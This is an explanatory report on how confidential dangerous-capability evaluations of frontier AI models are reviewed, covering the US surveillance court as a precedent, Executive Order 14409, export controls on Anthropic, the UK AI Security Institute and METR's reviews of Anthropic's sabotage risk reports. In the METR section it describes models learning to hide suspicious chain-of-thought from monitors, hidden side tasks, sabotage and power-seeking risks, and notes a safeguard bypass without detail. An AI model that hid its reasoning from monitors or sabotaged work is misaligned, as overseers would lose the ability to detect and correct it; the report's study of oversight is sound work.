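# Oversight of Confidential Frontier AI Evaluations by Closed Review Bodies

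## Background on confidential AI evaluations and closed oversight

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Before such a model is released, developers and some government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether the model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could cause such harm by acting on its own. Some findings are themselves hazardous, so the testers keep them confidential, and anyone who checks their work must do so out of public view. A closed review body examines secret material, deliberates in private and publishes little or nothing of what it saw.

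Closed review bodies are new to AI but have long been used to oversee intelligence work. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the "surveillance court") has ruled in secret on government surveillance requests since 1978, and Congress has added other overseers. Their record provides a large body of evidence on whether secret review can hold anyone to account.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

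An evaluation starts with a question about harm. The testers choose tasks to stand in for that harm, score the model or the people using it, and report the scores to whoever decides on release and safeguards.

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, could carry out a whole attack on a company network without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated corporate network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute limited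 its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems and left open how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

The developer normally decides what to do after such a score, and developers decide differently. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that capabilities at this level could help people create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, and that it had developed a separate line, Claude Fable, to offer them more broadly. OpenAI (2026) broadly released GPT-6 Astra while rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level under the company's own risk thresholds.

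Biology tests more often involve people, because much of the worry is about what a novice could do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use both the internet and AI models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks; four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with so few completions the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task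 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That trial was public research, but developers also run smaller ones to inform their own launches. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with basic internet resources and some also with a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 records that, after this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave meaningful help, and released it under a stricter tier of safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5, applying its "High" biology safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Both decisions were judgements made under uncertainty, which an outsider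 could not check from the final score alone.

### Reasons for withholding results

The AI Security Institute and Hong's team both published their scores, so results on a dangerous subject can still be published. The danger usually comes from details, such as a working attack or a prompt that defeats a safeguard. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with deep access learn about harmful capabilities, ways around the safeguards and weak points in the filters, all of which could help attackers if leaked. Withholding this material serves the public, but the case for doing so weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw.

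Publishing a test's tasks and answers can also spoil the test. Later models may be trained on them and then score well from memory, or a developer may tune a model to pass. Keeping a test usable is also in the public interest, but while this justifies keeping the tasks and answers secret, it seldom justifies withholding the score.

For the public, trade secrets are a weaker reason for confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can work out parts of its design, which a competitor would like to know. Protecting this information mostly benefits the developer, but the public has some stake in it too, since stolen designs can reach hostile states as well as rivals, and a developer will probably show more to reviewers who can keep a secret.

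The fourth reason for secrecy is embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks a company runs when outsiders see "concerning model behaviours", which are the behaviours the public has most reason to know about. A defender of secrecy could fairly argue that a confidential reviewer should see bad results first, because companies will test less thoroughly if every bad result becomes a headline, but this is a poor argument for showing the results to nobody.

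In practice, one document can contain all of this material, and the developer usually decides what to remove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment of AI companies, accepts that hazardous information justifies some omissions but argues that such reasons fall far short of explaining the current gaps in reporting. A closed review body is attractive because its members could read the whole document and judge which passages are hazardous and which are only awkward for the developer.

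### A four-part test of accountability

Whether such a body would hold anyone to account depends on what accountability means. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. From this comes a test in four parts:

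1. Someone outside gets the facts.
2. That person or body can demand reasons.
3. They can judge the facts and the reasons.
4. They can attach consequences.

In Bovens's account of accountability, the forum can be a court or an audit office, so closed hearings are not automatically ruled out. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. By this standard, a company that posts a safety report but takes no questions is partly open but not accountable. The actor must also be obliged to come forward, though the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit.

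Scholars disagree about the fourth part, and some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough without it. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because a sanction is possible, but he does not require the forum itself to impose it. Ombudsmen and many audit offices, for example, expose waste and suggest remedies they cannot enforce, and a parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A closed review body with no powers of its own could also meet his condition, provided its findings go to someone with the power to act on them.

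The developer answers to the closed review body, which must in turn answer to a legislature, a higher court or the public for how well it did its job. Secrecy makes it harder to hold the body accountable, because the people judging it may not see what the reviewers saw.

### Why Congress created a secret court in 1978

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the US intelligence agencies. It found that the FBI had wiretapped and bugged Martin Luther King Jr., that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and that the National Security Agency had received copies of international telegrams for decades. Presidents of both parties had claimed the power to wiretap for national security without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds, but did not decide whether it needed one for foreign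 powers and their agents.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was a compromise. Congress didn't want to leave the power to approve surveillance with the president, because the Church Committee had just exposed abuses of it, and officials feared leaks if applications went through the ordinary courts. The Act required the government to persuade a judge, but in secret and with no opposing party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

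The government's page on the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* gives two reasons for the one-sided (ex parte) hearing: telling targets about surveillance would generally defeat it, and the material is classified. Judges hear requests for criminal wiretaps the same way, but the target of a criminal wiretap normally learns of it afterwards and can contest it at trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never find out, so the secret hearing is the only one held. Closed review was still an improvement in 1978, because there had been no judicial review before it.

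### The four US institutions

The Chief Justice picks the 11 judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from among sitting federal district judges, for at most seven years each. Congress raised the number of judges from the original seven in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. The judges see the government's application, including classified facts, and a written analysis by the court's legal staff. According to the court, a judge can demand more information, hold a hearing, impose conditions, or refuse part or all of a request. Congress receives copies of the significant opinions. A small group of congressional leaders or their staff may now sit in on hearings, according to The Record's report *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court*.

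The court's work has widened since 1978. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*, recounts that Congress first confined the Act to electronic surveillance and later added physical searches and business records. The government used the business-records power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, to collect US telephone records in bulk. Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, covers the warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. The court approves a year's procedures for the whole programme and does not rule on each target. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news digest from the anoni.net community, reports that collection was continuing in early December under a one-year approval that the court gave in March.

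Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers and technical experts as amici curiae to give a view independent of the government's. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the presiding judges of the court and of its appeals court choose a pool of at least five people eligible for security clearance. The court must appoint an amicus when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The court's list of *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* has ten names, four of them technologists. An amicus sees the material the court considers relevant, addresses only the issues the court has identified, and cannot issue orders.

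An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it. Congress created the modern office in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The president nominates the inspectors general of the large departments and the Senate confirms them, while the heads of some smaller agencies appoint their own. Inspectors general have a right to the agency's records, can subpoena documents from outsiders, and report to the agency's head and to Congress. They cannot order the agency to change anything. In the Justice and Defense Departments, the head can block an inquiry that touches on national security, but must give written reasons, which go to Congress.

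The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has access to classified material and reviews whole counterterrorism programmes. The president nominates its five members, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, The Record reports. The board advises the president and Congress but cannot stop a programme. Former member Travis LeBlanc told Justin Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it needs three members to do business. The dismissal of LeBlanc and a colleague in January 2025 left it with one member, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

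### Limits of the comparison

A surveillance judge decides whether the government has legal authority over a person. The court describes most of its cases outside Section 702 as matters of "settled law and known technologies", in which the judge applies a fixed standard to the facts about one target. AI reviewers have no standard that firm, and the science they rely on is unsettled. In the same month that Hong and colleagues reported no significant effect in the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. The studies measured different things and do not contradict each other, but a reviewer who saw only one could easily misjudge the risk.

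Even experts are finding these judgments harder to make. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For the next version, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* noted that the tests the determination relied on most may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Legal training would do little to help a judge decide whether three experts are enough.

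AI models also change faster than the procedures that the surveillance court can sensibly approve for a year. Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts when the AI Security Institute first tested it, and a later version of the same model did so in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A review body's finding about the first version would have been out of date by the time of the second.

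The parties' roles also differ. In the surveillance court, the government is the applicant. In AI review, the applicant is usually a private company and the government may be the reviewer, as under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which applies to models above a classified threshold of cyber capability. Both the judge and the AI reviewer depend on evidence from one side, the judge on what the government files and the AI reviewer on what the developer makes available. A judge can refuse an application that has too little evidence, but outside evaluators often lack comparable leverage because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* observes, their access to frontier models still depends on the developer's discretion.

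## How governments now review frontier models in secret

In June 2026 the US government set out to formalize how developers give it access to their models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It called for a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers to show the government their strongest models before releasing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law against Anthropic, which then withdrew its two newest models worldwide. Officials finished the written rules for the voluntary procedure, known as the framework, by the 1 August deadline but have not made them public.

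### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the work to three departments, acting through the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days to do it. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing frontier models, had only a consulting role.

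The three departments had to build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order does not extend this process to other dangers, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and could share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order adds that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity) and others. It is unclear which determination this means. The most natural reading is that the NSA director sets the threshold, but it could also mean that the director decides whether a particular model crosses it. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican,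 took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A developer that disputes a designation needs to know whom to ask for reasons, and the order provides no appeal.

A developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the order lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes this as 30 days before public release, which could come later because the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with those partners first. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Thirty days is probably enough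 for automated cyber tests, but it is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models in this way. The order gives no criteria for choosing among them.

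Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order therefore does not prevent a developer from skipping the process and releasing its model anyway. But this disclaimer covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves whatever legal powers the departments already had. Section 5 also rules out lawsuits to enforce the order, so a company could not sue under the order if its model sat in review for 45 days or its secrets leaked.

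The order does not require the reviewers to report to Congress, publish anything or admit an outside member. Any such safeguards would have to come from the framework.

### CAISI's testing and the halt in publication

CAISI evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers, and it used to share some of its findings with the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI's publications included an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and earlier work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which Budd praised for helping businesses avoid unsafe products.

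On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

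The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. In a statement to the paper, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort" but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the officials concerned in response to the report.

The pause was not total, since in July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. Officials may have made an exception for joint work or for Chinese models, or they may have relaxed the pause by then. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cites the assessment and refers to reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing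 agreements with companies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If the reports are correct, outsiders lost access to the terms of the testing as well as some of its results.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

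It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit seeking the framework's release.

According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and obtained unrestricted help in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The government could not safely publish the method, but an independent reviewer with the right clearance could have tested it privately and judged whether it justified withdrawing the models from every user.

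The legal grounds were new too. The letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies", and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. But the firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

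On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Neither their names nor the reasons for choosing them are public, according to Protect Democracy. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

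### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with "a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model broadly the next day. Later in July, Google said it had also shown the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it.

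The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing. In its view, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, so the export controls act as an implied threat to every developer that follows.

The sequence fits that reading but does not prove it. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability, and it may have wanted good relations with the government regardless. Both episodes also came before the framework was ready, so they are weak evidence of how officials behave under it. They do show that the government can quickly attach a consequence to what it learns about a model. It imposed that consequence under export law, in a letter to a single company, without the safeguards that an ordinary licensing system might have, such as published criteria or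 a right of appeal.

### A finished framework that nobody may read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three sources, that only participating companies would receive the details.

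Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The definition excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

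If this account is accurate, the precautions mainly protect the model from theft or misuse during the review. Access logs would help an investigator trace a leak, but they would not show whether the reviewers had judged the model well. Spreading the review across several offices brings in more expertise but makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad decision. Undefined terms also give reviewers wide discretion, so a company that thought officials had treated it unfairly would struggle to show that they had departed from the rules.

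Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The first release came quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing readable in the 132 pages beyond the names of some officials involved. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework itself, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

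Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. As of early December 2026, the text is not known to have been released.

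### What is classified and what is only unpublished

Public debate often treats the whole system as classified, but the order classifies only part of it. The table separates the main pieces.

| Item | Status | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber benchmark | Classified under the order | Government reviewers; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios | The same |
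| Text of the framework | Not classified by the order; unpublished | Officials and participating companies |
| Names of the trusted partners | Unpublished | Officials and the companies concerned |
| CAISI's evaluations of US models | Public reports reportedly paused in June | CAISI and other agencies |

In August officials seemed to accept that the framework itself was unclassified. When asked about its contents, the White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy based its case on this distinction, so it asked only for procedures, terms and names, and did not ask for the benchmark or threshold.

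In October, the government withheld the framework document under three FOIA exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government. The use of Exemption 1 implies that at least part of the seven-page document is classified, despite what the official said in August. The classified part might, for instance, be a passage about the threshold. A classified passage does not normally justify withholding the unclassified text around it, but the government says it could not reasonably separate out anything for release.

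Exemption 5 seems a poor fit for a final document that officials have already reviewed with outside companies, though it would fit a late draft better. A judge in a FOIA case can read disputed records in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. That would be a small closed review, with the advantage that the requester can argue against the government without seeing the text.

### The administration's case for secrecy

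The administration has given few public reasons for the secrecy. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. The *Journal*'s sources linked the pause in CAISI's reports to worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why the framework was private.

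Publishing the benchmark would spoil the tests and show foreign intelligence services which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. Much of this applies to the exact threshold too. The argument for secrecy is weaker for a list of procedures, since knowing that a review lasts 30 days or who can take part does not help anyone break into a network. Whether to name trusted partners is harder to decide, because hackers might target a small utility if they knew it held an unreleased model. Officials could therefore have good reason to withhold some names even if they published the selection criteria.

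Companies may also be more willing to submit a model if the process is private. But secrecy could well deter companies outside the first group. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

### The objections

The critics disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but most accept that some secrecy is necessary. Budd's letter, written before the framework existed, is the mildest. He supports the NSA's involvement, which he calls critical, and asks that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible", because published findings help other researchers and strengthen US companies.

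Khanna objects to instability in CAISI's leadership and to its reported decision to stop publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, but not to the framework itself. The administration had requested that work in its own AI Action Plan. The usual argument for secrecy, that publication could help an attacker, hardly seems to apply to a finding that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the reported block on CAISI's assessment reports and to reply by 1 September.

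The libertarian Cato Institute objects that secret evaluations undermine trust. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that outside evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which hidden evaluations cannot do. He expects people to suspect favouritism when a model passes and political punishment when one does not. He accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm if the government had cleared the model.

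Londoño's account of what evaluations are for leaves out that a closed review can make people safer without reassuring them, if reviewers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before release. But the public has to trust that this happened, and a government that wanted credit for a careful review couldn't show that it had done one.

The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse of power. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it fears that secret rules would let an administration delay one company's model while clearing a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election, without anyone finding out. Both cases are hypothetical, and it has no evidence that either has happened. It proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a role for Congress,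 where members have already introduced bills.

On accountability, Protect Democracy points out that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and companies that officials exclude cannot find out why. The problem begins with the first part of the four-part test, because nobody outside the arrangement has the facts. The group adds that delay makes this worse, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. By the time a court orders disclosure, officials may have reviewed several more under rules that nobody could question.

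In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, Semafor reported. They asked for "the parameters of the process", a much narrower request than asking for the test results or the benchmark.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can test models privately and still publish some of its findings. It published the score and limits of its network-attack test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group of organizations. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July likewise reported a safeguard failure.

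Under these publication terms, the institute controls what the public sees. Readers cannot learn from a published evaluation which other tests the institute ran, or whether a developer asked it to leave something out. The institute is right to withhold details that would help an attacker, but outsiders have to trust its judgement about which details those are. Its record is better evidence that publishing scores is feasible than that it publishes everything it safely could.

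The institute is part of a government department, so a minister answers for it in Parliament and a select committee can question its officials. This makes it more clearly accountable than a US review spread across several offices under unpublished rules. But it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it relies on developers agreeing to give it access. Its findings have an effect only if the developer, a minister or the public acts on them.

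Its access to American models may now also depend on Washington. Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence for any foreign person, which on its face included British government testers. It is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under the framework, and the British government did not respond to Axios's request for comment. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

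## Outside reviewers who see what companies withhold

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has carried out a private version of closed review since 2025. It reads material that Anthropic keeps from the public, questions the company's staff about it and publishes an opinion. METR has no legal power to demand anything, and it works under a non-disclosure agreement. But it has described its procedure in far more detail than the US government has described its framework, and it has identified the points where it could not check what Anthropic told it.

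Most of this work concerns Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### What METR receives and what it asks for

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered harmful actions that a model might take on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

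A reviewer cannot tell from the documents a company hands over what the company left out. METR tried to get around this with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic had told METR about any innovation that would make the model substantially more capable. A final, catch-all assumption was that researchers knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. To mislead a reviewer who uses such a checklist, a company would have to make a false statement rather than just leave out a document. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

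To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is weak support for the answers, and ten would provide more.

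METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, and one of these requests led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first said there had been a negligible amount of this pressure in training. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but it would have stood if METR had accepted it. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

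The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some answers made its judgement more favourable while others made it less so. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and private details of the scan persuaded METR to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic's staff had then checked by hand.

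In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had uncaught errors. A company can more easily admit such problems to a confidential reviewer than in a public report.

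Readers see only the outcome of some of these exchanges. METR had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. It dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, and marked it as resolved by private correspondence without giving the explanation. Readers can at least see from the label that there was an objection and that they have not seen the answer.

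Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response. METR also promised another review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion.

A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion and still reject its argument. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR found too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing response as a "no."

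METR had made a similar complaint in March. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up.

METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests had given no sign that the model could automate research, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would not have known that the company's evidence had not been enough to convince it.

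### Who controls the text

Anthropic decides what to redact from its own risk reports, and METR comments on those decisions. In October 2025 METR judged the redactions by four criteria: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed those reasons fairly against the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. They mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data.

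METR asked Anthropic to summarize some redacted material about the differences between models because METR's conclusions depended on it. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but it omits the estimate itself. This is a useful compromise because readers at least learn what kind of evidence the reviewer relied on.

In March 2026 Anthropic redacted five passages from a report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing them would do the company some harm without telling the public much about the risk. It thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm, and that it should also have cited operational security as a reason for the safety redaction. But METR did not assess whether the report should have included the further information that Anthropic gave it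 privately. A company could therefore leave awkward material out of the original document and still pass a review of its redactions.

Anthropic also has some control over METR's own reviews, and the terms have varied.

| Review | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
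| October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from one of two publications |

A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a draft to get it published. METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone in October 2025, and it makes similar assurances about its conclusions in later reviews, but outsiders can't compare the drafts. A company that did use its veto would also leave the public with only the favourable reviews. In the March agreement, Anthropic reduced this danger by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had then failed to appear, people would have had reason to ask why. METR said that in future it wanted companies to have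 the right only to redact reviews, not to block them.

### What a redaction statement tells a reader

In May 2026 METR applied its methods to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the four companies, covering 16 February to 16 March. The report opens by stating that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, none of the companies had redacted any further information that was "important to our conclusions".

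A reader can infer from this that METR saw confidential material and considered whether leaving it out would mislead anyone. Someone who trusts METR can treat the published reasoning as more or less complete and argue with it on that basis. The statement also exposes METR to some risk, because if a leak or lawsuit later revealed a redacted passage that plainly contradicted the report, METR would have to explain why it had called the passage unimportant.

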